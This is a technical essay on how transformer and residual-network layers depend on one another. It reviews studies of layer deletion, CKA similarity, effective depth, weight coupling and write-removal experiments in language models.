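In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) described residual image networks as collections of paths. Each block doubles the number of paths, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$. They proposed that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, and tested this by damaging trained networks.

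In "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks", Veit et al. (2016) tested a network of 110 layers in 54 blocks, trained to classify the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They removed one block at a time, keeping its skip connection and not retraining the network. The error barely changed for most blocks and rose modestly only for those that reduce the image's resolution. When they removed any single layer from a plain 15-layer network, accuracy fell to chance. Removing a layer breaks the plain network's only path from input to output, while removing a block from the residual network leaves $2^{53}$ of its $2^{54}$ paths intact.

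Veit and colleagues found that the error rose gradually as they removed more blocks, and also as they shuffled the order of the blocks. The full network got 6.10% of images wrong. Removing ten blocks roughly tripled the error, to around 20%, though they call the loss from removing up to ten blocks slight. With twenty removed, performance collapsed.

Paths of different lengths suffer unequally from such damage. After the removal of $d$ blocks out of $n$, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

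$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves about 10% of the paths through ten blocks intact, but only 0.035% of those through 27. Veit and colleagues take this as a clue that the network relies on its short paths.

They then looked for the paths that carry the training signal. In a trained network, they sent the gradient backwards along one randomly chosen path at a time and measured its size at the end. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They then multiplied the average size for each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. Only 0.45% of all paths are in this range, and most pass through about 27 blocks.

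Adding up gradient sizes in this way ignores possible cancellation between paths, so the result is an estimate. Veit and colleagues found some independent support by training a network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

The paper's experimental results have held up better than its description of the network as an ensemble. NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, published its six reviews, and several reviewers objected to that description. One pointed out that dividing the output into $2^n$ paths is exact only for linear blocks. Another offered a simpler explanation for why the network still works after losing a block. If each block's write is small compared with the sum, removing one changes little, whether or not the paths work like separate models. This reviewer reported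 confirming experimentally that the writes are small. Deleting blocks is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because both predict that losing one block does little harm and losing many does a lot.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers another kind of evidence for the ensemble reading. It describes a network only 14 layers deep, with ten residual functions side by side in each block and as many parameters as a 110-layer residual network. The shallow network misclassified 6.42% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the deep one. This shows that the task does not need 110 layers in sequence, but not how a 110-layer network uses its layers, since equally accurate networks can work differently.

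### Normalisation and nonlinear blocks

Real transformers are not linear, which limits how far we can divide their output among paths. Suppose layer 2 writes the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and nothing if the input is 1 or less. The embedding supplies 1 and layer 1 adds 0.5, so layer 2 receives 1.5 and writes 0.5. It would have written nothing if it had received only the embedding or only layer 1's write. The 0.5 depends on both, so no division of it between the two paths is correct in the way that $0.4 + 0.2$ was in the linear example.

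MLPs are nonlinear in this way, and Elhage and colleagues say they cannot expand through MLPs as they do through attention. The dependency graph doesn't need that expansion. Layer 2 in this example still has both the embedding and layer 1's write as direct inputs, and the output is still the exact sum of the embedding and the two writes. The nonlinearity only prevents the finer division of an $L$-layer network into $2^L$ paths.

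A version of that division does survive for very small changes. Near a given input, each block behaves almost linearly, and if $J_k$ is the matrix of its slopes there, the derivative of the final state is

$$\frac{\partial h^{(L)}}{\partial h^{(0)}} = (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

This product expands into exactly $2^L$ terms, one for each path. A NIPS reviewer noticed that the path description fits the gradients of Veit and colleagues' network better than it fits the network's output. But the slopes are calculated at one input, and they may change if we remove everything a layer adds.

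Normalisation causes trouble even before a write reaches a nonlinear block. The size by which RMSNorm divides the state depends on all the writes together. The usual reply is to freeze it: run the model once, record the size $s$, and treat it as a constant. The normalised input then splits exactly into one part per write,

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(l)}\big) = \frac{\gamma \odot h^{(0)}}{s} + \frac{\gamma \odot w^{(1)}}{s} + \dots + \frac{\gamma \odot w^{(l)}}{s}$$

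where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues rely on the same fact when they say that normalisation can merge into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

However, the frozen formula gives the wrong answer once someone changes a write. Suppose a state has two coordinates, $(3, 4)$, and one write supplied the 3 and another the 4. Its root-mean-square size is 3.54, so, ignoring $\gamma$, the next layer receives 0.85 in the first coordinate after normalisation. If the write that supplied the 4 is removed, the frozen formula still gives 0.85. In the real model, the size drops to 2.12 and the first coordinate rises by two thirds to 1.41, even though the removed write contributed nothing to it.

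The error shrinks quickly for smaller writes. In this example the removed write had 80% of the state's length. Removing a write with 10% of the length, at right angles to everything else, changes the state's length by only 0.5%. Freezing is therefore fairly safe when removing one ordinary write among many, but unsafe when removing a very large write or many writes together. For the original run, with nothing removed, it gives each write's exact contribution to a normalised input.

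### Additive but not linear

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, takes the objection further in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He accepts that a late state is the sum of everything written before it, but doubts that this helps anyone predict what the model will do. Suppose we add a vector $v$ to the state after layer 10, as people do to steer a model's behaviour. Layers 11 to 20 all receive altered inputs and change their own writes in nonlinear ways. The state after layer 20 is still a sum, but many of its terms are different, whereas if the stream were linear in a useful sense, the state would change by $v$ or by some simple function of $v$.

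He adds that a plain network without skip connections is "linear" in the same sense, so the term would apply to every network. The plain network's state after each layer is also a weighted sum of all layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

Hewitt is right that we can't predict from a list of writes in one run what the model would do if we changed one of them. He concludes that methods such as the logit lens must be justified by their results, not by the architecture. But his comparison with plain networks does not weaken the case for the dense graph. The weight on an earlier layer is 1 if the next layer receives that layer's output and 0 if it does not. A plain network has zeros everywhere except at the latest layer, which makes it a chain, while a transformer has ones throughout.

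The sum is most useful at the end of the model, where no later layer processes it. Hewitt notes that the prediction is log-linear in the last layer's state, meaning that the scores for the next token are linear in it. If the final normalisation is frozen, those scores therefore split exactly into one contribution from each write. Each contribution is that write's direct effect.

Hewitt points out that an MLP whose first matrix has full rank can read every direction in the stream. This weakens the claim that each layer picks out only the part of the stream it needs because it begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix. Attention heads do ignore most directions, because their matrices reduce thousands of dimensions to 64 or 128. A head can therefore read an early write and miss most of what later layers have added, whereas an MLP generally receives all of it at once.

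## The case that the layers are nearly a chain

In a trained transformer, the state after one layer usually looks much like the state after the next. Some researchers infer that layers deal mainly with their neighbours, so that a chain describes the model well enough even though every earlier write remains in the sum. Yukun Zhang, Qing Dong and Kemu Xu turn this idea into a formal assumption in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*. Let $\bar h^{(l)}$ be the average, over all token positions, of the vectors after layer $l$. They assume that

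$$I\big(\bar h^{(l)};\, \bar h^{(l+2)} \mid \bar h^{(l+1)}\big) \le \varepsilon_l$$

where the $\varepsilon_l$ are on average much smaller than the information that the averaged embeddings hold about the text. Someone who knows the average after layer 11 would then learn almost nothing more about the average after layer 12 from the average after layer 10. They call this near-Markov information flow.

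The full state is an exact chain, so the quantity on the left is zero for it, and any slack must come from averaging over tokens. Attention uses the separate token vectors rather than their average, so two paragraphs with almost the same average after layer 11 can have quite different averages after layer 12.

Zhang, Dong and Xu conclude that information about the text can rise only slightly from one layer to the next. They then describe each model by a single curve of information against depth, divided into three segments. But the data processing inequality requires a chain that begins with the text, and their assumption only relates the averages to one another.

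In Llama and Qwen models, two prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order have the same average embedding, because these models encode position inside attention. After layer 1 the averages generally differ, because each token has attended to different predecessors. The average has therefore gained information about the text, which can happen even when the near-Markov assumption holds perfectly.

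### What the similarity test measures

Nobody can estimate this conditional information directly for a large language model, so Zhang, Dong and Xu use a similarity score called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Run $n$ texts through the model and put the averaged states after one layer into a matrix $H$, with one row per text. Do the same for another layer to get $H'$, and subtract each column's mean. Then

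$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\lVert H'^{\top} H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top} H \rVert_F \, \lVert H'^{\top} H' \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other, and it equals 1 when one set of states is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. If each state is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation.

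Writing $C_{i,j}$ for the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, they compute a residual for each layer:

$$r_l = \big| C_{l,l+2} - C_{l,l+1}\, C_{l+1,l+2} \big|$$

Zhang, Dong and Xu argue that in an exact Markov chain, the similarity between layers two steps apart would equal the product of the two adjacent-layer similarities. The residual, which measures departure from this rule, would then be zero. They accept a model as near-Markov if its residual averages less than 0.03 over its layers. They tested eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,631 paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The averages ranged from 0.002 to 0.025, so all eight passed.

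The product rule is correct for a chain of single numbers with a joint normal distribution, where correlations multiply. It does not hold for vectors. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent with variance 1, and suppose the state goes from $(a, b)$ to $(a, 0.1b)$ and back to $(a, b)$. Each state determines the next, so this is an exact chain. A residual network can produce it by writing $-0.9b$ to the second coordinate at one layer and $+0.9b$ at the next. The CKA between either outer state and the middle one is

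$$\frac{1 + 0.1^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 0.1^4}} \approx 0.71$$

while the two outer states are identical and have a CKA of 1. The product rule predicts 0.51, so the residual is 0.49. An exact chain has missed the threshold by a factor of sixteen.

Models can also pass for reasons unrelated to dependence. Suppose the adjacent similarities are 0.99 and 0.99 and the similarity across two layers is 0.98. The residual is 0.0001, whatever the layers read from one another. In fact, adjacent similarities this high make failure impossible. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables of text-to-text similarities, and the angle between the outer layers cannot exceed the sum of the two adjacent angles or fall below their difference. It follows that

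$$r_l \le \sqrt{\big(1 - C_{l,l+1}^2\big)\big(1 - C_{l+1,l+2}^2\big)}$$

With both adjacent similarities at 0.99, the residual cannot exceed 0.02.

Neighbouring layers in real models have very similar states. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured CKA between token-averaged states in sixteen language models, using 10,000 passages of web text. Neighbouring layers averaged 0.988 in OLMo-2-7B, so the model would pass the near-Markov test however its layers depended on each other. The average in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.964, which leaves some room to fail the test. Passing would therefore tell us a little more about the similarities, but it still wouldn't establish whether the layers form a chain.

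An earlier version of Zhang, Dong and Xu's method for finding segment boundaries assumed that CKA rises and falls with mutual information. They dropped that assumption because it doesn't hold in general for high-dimensional data. But they still use the CKA residual as a stand-in for conditional mutual information, which assumes a similar link between those two quantities.

### How similar states arise from addition

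Gahtan and colleagues work out what CKA would be in a residual stream that starts from nothing and receives uncorrelated writes, all with the same covariance. For an earlier state $i$ and a later state $j$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(h^{(i)}, h^{(j)}) = \frac{i}{j}$$

After 20 layers, neighbouring states already have a similarity of about 0.95, although no write resembles any other. These values also satisfy the product rule exactly:

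$$\frac{i}{i+1} \cdot \frac{i+1}{i+2} = \frac{i}{i+2}$$

Adding the writes together is therefore enough to give a stream of this kind a perfect score on the near-Markov test. The calculation uses only the covariances of the writes, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square.

Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth. For a model with $L$ layers, their formula is equivalent to

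$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{i,j}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run over all the layers. This is one divided by the average CKA, counting each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. It equals $L$ if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, has an effective depth of 1.47. The figure might suggest that the model wastes most of its layers, but Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Uncorrelated writes of equal covariance give $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 for any number of layers.

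Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this reference value, mainly because their writes are correlated. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, dropped below it once Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. Without that step, a few very long vectors can dominate the average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first position reaches about 310 times the usual length. Such vectors are a problem for any test that averages over tokens, including the near-Markov one.

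Models with random weights had about the same effective depth as trained ones. For OLMo-2-7B, effective depth per layer was 0.036 with random weights and 0.037 after training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the random version was lower, at 0.035 compared with 0.046. High similarity between neighbouring states is therefore largely a product of the architecture and is present before training.

Other researchers use "effective depth" to mean the number of layers that contribute meaningfully to an answer. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that the effective share of layers stayed about the same across Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It did not rise on harder problems or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports some contrary evidence from a relational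 reasoning task, where some larger models reached plausible predictions in fewer layers when the task was easier. Neither result says much about whether the layers form a chain, because the fact that some layers contribute little does not show where the useful layers get their input.

### Layers as small corrections

A better argument for the near-chain view rests on the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer nudges the state in a direction that lowers the prediction error. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) traces this idea to research on residual image networks, including a 2018 paper by Jastrzębski and colleagues. Gahtan and colleagues describe that paper as distinguishing early layers, which build representations, from later ones, which refine them. Repeated correction suits a chain because each correction needs only the current estimate, not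 the earlier ones.

Language models show some of the expected signs. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured how straight a path the vector at one position follows through the layers. They scaled every layer's write to length 1, added the writes up, and divided the number of layers by the length of the sum, so a perfectly straight path scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 would mean the sum has a length of about 7.5, compared with about 5.7 if the writes pointed in unrelated directions. Successive writes therefore point in somewhat similar directions, though the path is far from straight.

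The hypothesis that layers gradually refine the next-token prediction mostly describes the second half of the model. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and found that the intermediate prediction moved little towards the final one in the first half, then began to approach it quickly. They propose four overlapping stages, in which the model combines nearby tokens into words and names, builds features from context, turns these into candidate predictions, and sharpens the result. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain again in the last layers.

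Even where refinement is a good description, the "current estimate" is the whole running sum. The states then form a chain, as they do in any standard transformer, but this doesn't imply that each layer's write depends mainly on the write just before it. The near-chain view conflicts with the dense graph only if it includes that claim about writes.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Experiments that remove or reorder layers provide more direct evidence about this claim. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a transformer version of the deletion experiment that Veit and colleagues ran on image networks. Deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The paper links this robustness to the idea that adjacent layers hold similar representations.

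Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of text. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

The ends of the model were more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues explain this by treating that layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers ruined the Pythia models' predictions but left most of GPT-2's intact. The later conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also reports that most of the damage occurs in the early and final layers.

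I think this robustness is evidence against a near-chain for the layers' writes. People sometimes count it as evidence for one because it fits a picture of small, similar steps.

Swapping layers 3 and 4 makes layer 4 run without layer 3's write. If layer 4 depended mainly on that write, the swap should do serious damage, but swapping adjacent layers in the middle of these models does little.

Lad and colleagues matched their swap and deletion tests, so that a swap ran the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5 and the corresponding deletion ran 1-2-4-5. In both, layer 4 receives the state after layer 2 and produces the same write. The only difference is that in the swapped model, layer 3 then adds its own write before layer 5 runs. The swapped model does better, so this extra write must be useful to layer 5 and above, or to the output, even though layer 4 never received it. In an intact model, layer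 3's write reaches layer 5 by going around layer 4.

Lad and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that some neighbouring layers commute, meaning their order makes little difference. Such layers are closer to working in parallel than in sequence. The measurements are averages over many tokens, though, and the order could matter much more for particular kinds of text.

### Blocks that respond alike

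Aubry and colleagues offer another kind of evidence for a special relation between neighbours. For each block they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the block's write changes when its input changes slightly. They left out the skip connection, which would otherwise have made all the blocks look alike. They then split each Jacobian into its singular vectors:

$$J_l = U_l S_l V_l^{\top}$$

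The columns of $V_l$ are the input directions to which the block responds, the columns of $U_l$ are the directions in which it then writes, and $S_l$ holds the strength of each response. To compare blocks $l$ and $m$, they computed

$$A = U_m^{\top} J_l V_m$$

using only the strongest directions of block $m$. If $A$ is close to the strongest values in $S_l$, the two blocks respond to the same directions and write in the same directions. Aubry and colleagues call such blocks coupled.

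They found coupling in more than 30 trained language models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling grew during training and became more pronounced between adjacent layers. Models with stronger coupling also scored higher on benchmarks ($R^2 = 0.8$). Models therefore acquire coupling through training, unlike the similarity of states.

But two blocks can be coupled without the later one reading what the earlier one writes. Suppose both blocks respond only to changes in coordinate 1 and write only to coordinate 2. They are perfectly coupled, yet nothing the earlier block writes affects the later one. If the later block instead responds to coordinate 2 and writes to coordinate 3, it reads everything the earlier block writes, yet their coupling is zero. The score compares the blocks' responses with each other and their writes with each other, but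 dependence requires the earlier block's writes to line up with the later block's responses.

### Why similar neighbours do not rule out distant readings

A state can resemble its neighbour because the latest layer added little to it. Gahtan and colleagues found that the average write was 54% as long as the state in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. The similarity that seems to favour a near-chain therefore also means that most of each layer's input was already in the stream before the latest write.

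A network could have layer 1 write a value $b$ to coordinate 1, layers 2 to 29 make small changes to coordinate 2, and layer 30 copy coordinate 1 into coordinate 3. Neighbouring states would be almost identical up to layer 29, but what layer 30 writes would depend entirely on what layer 1 wrote. The layers between leave $b$ unchanged, which preserves it for layer 30 and also helps keep their states similar.

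An experiment by Gahtan and colleagues shows that the similarity between states is a poor measure of access to early writes. They trained small 12-layer transformers on Shakespeare's text, character by character, and multiplied the running sum by a constant $\gamma$ before every addition ($\gamma = 1$ in an ordinary transformer). Since each layer makes two additions, setting $\gamma = 0.75$ shrinks an early write to about 0.3% of its original size ten layers later, unless another layer writes it again. Yet the average similarity between neighbouring states was 0.95, against 0.96 in the ordinary model, and effective depth barely changed.

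With $\gamma$ at 0.5 or 0.25, the states became less alike, but these models learned only how often each character occurs. The two settings that trained successfully had almost the same similarity scores, even though they gave later layers very different access to early writes. To find out which earlier writes a layer uses, researchers have to remove them from its input and see whether its own write changes.

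## How far apart the layers that depend on each other are

If the layers are nearly a chain, removing the write just before a layer should change that layer's write a lot, while removing a write from a much earlier layer should hardly matter. In the dense graph, a write from twenty layers back can matter as much as the latest one.

To find out how far apart dependent layers are, some researchers compare the layers' weights, which show what connections are possible. Others run a model, remove something one layer wrote to the residual stream, and measure how later layers' writes change.

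### Channels in the weights

Elhage and colleagues compared the matrix through which one attention head writes with the matrix through which a later head reads, for a few heads in small models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the comparison to every head and MLP neuron in seven models, the largest of which is Pythia-6.9B. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes and $R$ the matrix through which a later component reads, their coupling coefficient is

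$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so for two neurons $C$ is the cosine of the angle between what the first writes and what the second reads, ignoring its sign. If the earlier neuron writes along $(1, 0)$ and the later one reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the coefficient is 0.6.

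A head reads and writes along many directions at once, and $C^2$ is then a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,m} p_k\, q_m \cos^2\theta_{km}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th direction, $q_m$ is the same share for the writer's $m$-th direction, and $\theta_{km}$ is the angle between these directions. If a head reads two perpendicular directions equally strongly and an earlier head writes only along one of them, $C^2$ is 0.5.

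Unrelated components also overlap a little. For random directions, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the stream. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.036. Wang measures how many standard deviations each pair of heads lies above or below this chance level.

In models with random weights, the coupling between nearly all pairs of heads is close to chance. In trained GPT-2 small, for the channel through which an earlier head affects a later head's keys, 55% of pairs are at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% are at least two below. Models therefore learn this coupling, whereas Gahtan and colleagues found that neighbouring states are similar even in untrained models.

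In GPT-2 small, strong coupling occurs over both short and long distances. Wang numbers the model's layers from 0 to 11. Heads in layers 2 to 6 couple strongly to heads one to three layers later. Heads in layer 0 couple more weakly than chance to heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly to heads in layers 10 and 11. Neurons in late layers also read the directions that the embedding uses. The share of neurons that do this more than chance, minus the share that do it less, rises from 8% in layer 0 to 88% in layer 11.

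GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next one. A neuron in layer 11 that reads along the embedding directions may therefore be reading candidate predictions that layers 8 and 9 wrote there, rather than the original embedding, which is the most distant write. The coupling coefficient compares only directions, so it cannot distinguish between the two sources.

Wang also selects individual pairs of heads with unusually strong coupling and treats them as linked. Grouping the published counts for GPT-2 small by distance gives:

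| Layers between writer and reader | Possible pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 apart | 4,320 | 267 | 6.2% |
| 4 to 6 apart | 3,024 | 193 | 6.4% |
| 7 to 9 apart | 1,728 | 199 | 11.5% |
| 10 or 11 apart | 432 | 58 | 13.4% |

Wang concludes from these counts that heads communicate over long ranges. The counts don't quite show this, because Wang compares each pair only with other pairs the same number of layers apart. If the typical coefficient were 0.10 for adjacent layers and 0.05 for layers ten apart, a pair ten layers apart with a coefficient of 0.09 would stand out, even though it would be weaker than the average adjacent pair. The higher share at long distances means that the strongest distant pairs stand out further from other distant pairs, not that distant layers are more strongly coupled than adjacent ones.

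Earlier work had found strong channels between some distant heads. Wang credits Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Talking Heads* (2024) with showing that specific pairs communicate over low-rank channels, which use only a few of the residual stream's directions.

Some strongly coupled pairs correspond to connections the model is known to use. Five heads in layers 5 to 7 of GPT-2 small behave as induction heads. Wang's ranking of what writes into their keys puts the same layer-4 head first for all five. That head records the previous token at each position. These connections span one to three layers.

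The evidence for longer connections is less direct. Wang divided the linked heads of GPT-2 small into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads and two heads from the indirect-object circuit, a group of about two dozen heads that researchers had traced by hand. Wang fixed each of the 30 heads' output at its average and gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. This removed 94.7% of the advantage the model normally gets from having seen the block before. Fixing the outputs of random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, typically removed 1.9%.

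Freezing the community therefore shows that it matters as a group, but does not test any single link, long or short. The result also depends on the model. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets of heads removed 97% of the same advantage, almost as much as freezing the community did.

Another limit is that doubling everything a head writes leaves $C$ unchanged, so a head with a strong coupling may write almost nothing on most texts. Wang accepts that the map shows potential connections but not what passes along them for a given input.

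### Skipping a layer

To measure actual use, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, intervened on a running model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and recorded what every layer wrote. They then ran the same text again but skipped one layer, $s$, so that the state passed it unchanged and all the layers above responded to the difference. For each later layer $l$, they computed the relative change in its write:

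$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert w^{(l)} - \tilde{w}^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert w^{(l)} \rVert}$$

where $\tilde{w}^{(l)}$ is the write in the altered run. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ wrote exactly what it would have written anyway, and a value of 1 means that the change was as long as the original write. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a model may need some layers only rarely.

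Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed later layers' writes, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's predictions, so their writes must affect the output mostly directly rather than through later layers. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as gradual refinement of the prediction. Logit-lens readings also begin to approach the final answer at about the depth where the effect of skipping a layer on later writes weakens.

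This is evidence against each layer in the upper half of the model depending mainly on the layer just before it. If layer 60 relied mainly on what layer 59 added to the residual stream, skipping layer 59 would greatly change what layer 60 adds.

Csordás and colleagues then separated effects on the current token from effects on future tokens. They picked a position, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured layers' writes only at later positions, so any change had to travel through attention. Skipping layers in the second half barely affected later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Later tokens therefore get information from earlier ones mostly from the lower half of the model.

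Csordás and colleagues found that the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens stayed about the same as maths problems got harder and as questions required more steps of reasoning. They used 20 examples at each level of difficulty.

The skipping test measures a layer's total effect on the layers above, so it cannot show how far a direct connection reaches. Without layer 5, layer 6 receives a different input and writes something different, which in turn changes what layer 7 writes, and so on up the network. By layer 30 the accumulated change may be large even if layer 30 makes no direct use of layer 5's write. A chain and a dense graph can therefore both produce a large $D(5, 30)$.

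### Removing a write from one later layer

A second experiment by Csordás and colleagues avoids this problem. They kept the original run, subtracted layer $s$'s write from the input of a single later layer, and recomputed only that layer. If $h$ is the normal input to layer $l$ and $g_l(h)$ its normal write, the measure becomes

$$D_{\text{direct}}(s,l) = \frac{\lVert g_l(h) - g_l(h - w^{(s)}) \rVert}{\lVert g_l(h) \rVert}$$

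The paper's formula subtracts the whole state entering layer $s$, but its text describes removing only that layer's contribution. Every layer between $s$ and $l$ keeps its original write, so small changes can't accumulate from layer to layer. If the value is large for two layers that are twenty apart, the later one depends directly on what the earlier one wrote.

Csordás and colleagues found distant layers that depend on each other. Their heat map of effects on future tokens only, for Llama 3.1 70B, has a few bright spots. They interpret these as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, like induction heads, and note that the interacting layers are not necessarily close together. Because they recorded the largest change over all tokens, a single token anywhere in the ten maths problems is enough to produce a bright spot. The map therefore shows that distant layers can depend on each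 other, but not how common this is.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to Qwen3-8B-Base, also on GSM8K. They averaged the relative change over token positions instead of taking the largest, so their values better reflect typical dependence. Removing writes from middle layers changed later layers more than removing writes from outer layers did. The same general pattern appeared in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

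In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer while the model read the problem, then restored it while the model wrote its answer. Skipping the layer could therefore affect the answer only through what the model had computed from the problem. Skipping middle layers again had the largest effect. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the upper half of the network contributes little to later tokens, although the two studies divide the network differently.

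These results show which layers produce influential writes, but not how far away the layers that read them are. A write from layer 15 could matter mostly to layer 16, mostly to layer 30, or to both, and the middle layers would rank as the most influential in each case.

Normalisation also complicates the removal test. Removing a write usually shortens the state, so normalisation scales up what remains. Layer $l$ may then write something slightly different even if none of its heads or neurons reads the removed direction. A small value of $D_{\text{direct}}$ is therefore weak evidence that one layer reads another.

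The growth of the residual stream makes it harder to judge how distance affects the dependence between layers. Suppose the stream starts at zero and the layers add uncorrelated writes of equal length. Layer 5's write then makes up a tenth of the squared length of layer 11's input, but only a fortieth of layer 41's. We would expect its influence to fade in later layers simply because other writes dilute it. But in layer 41's input, the writes from layers 5 and 40 are equally large. A fair test of distance therefore compares how a single layer responds to writes from near and distant earlier layers.

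Real writes also differ in length, and removing a longer write will usually cause a larger change. Subtracting a random vector of the same length from the same input would show how much of that change comes from length alone.

### What neighbouring layers compute together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, provide numbers for layers that sit next to each other. Start from a state $h$ and apply layer $i$, then layer $j$. The result is

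$$h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big)$$

If layer $i$ were missing, layer $j$ would receive $h$ and write $g_j(h)$. The effect of layer $i$ on layer $j$'s write is the difference,

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

which is zero if layer $j$ writes the same thing either way.

The same quantity comes out of four separate runs. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of applying only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order, and skipping the rest. With no layers at all, $F^{\emptyset}(h) = h$. Then

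$$\delta_{ij}(h) = F^{\{i,j\}}(h) - F^{\{j\}}(h) - F^{\{i\}}(h) + h$$

In words, take the result of both layers together and subtract what each does alone. The starting state has then gone once too often, so add it back. This method, called inclusion and exclusion, extends to any set of layers $T$:

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S(h)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of layers in $T$. Kim and Lim call $U_T$ the connected component of the set. For three layers, everything cancels except four versions of the third layer's write:

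$$U_{\{1,2,3\}}(h) = g_3\big(F^{\{1,2\}}(h)\big) - g_3\big(F^{\{1\}}(h)\big) - g_3\big(F^{\{2\}}(h)\big) + g_3(h)$$

Suppose two coordinates start at 0, layer 1 adds 1 to the first, and layer 2 adds 1 to the second. If layer 3 writes their product, the connected component is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If layer 3 writes their sum instead, the connected component is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. The sum still depends on both earlier layers, but no part of it requires the two together.

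Kim and Lim divided the length of each connected component by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the group are present. They measured this on text from WikiText-103 and averaged over every group of adjacent layers. In Pythia-6.9B the values were:

| Layers in the group | Before training | After 64,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
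| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 |

The Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps, so the later checkpoint is less than halfway through training. Kim and Lim found increases at every group size in all seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models they tested. For pairs, the trained values ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. For groups of six, they ranged from 0.37 in Amber-7B to the 1.40 in the table.

These values can exceed 1 because they are not shares of a write. The component for a pair of layers combines two versions of the last layer's write, while the component for six layers combines 32, so the rise from 0.54 to 1.40 in the right-hand column doesn't mean that six layers are more tightly connected than two. If all the versions had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, the values would be about 1.4 for pairs and 5.7 for groups of six, both well above the measured 0.54 and 1.40.

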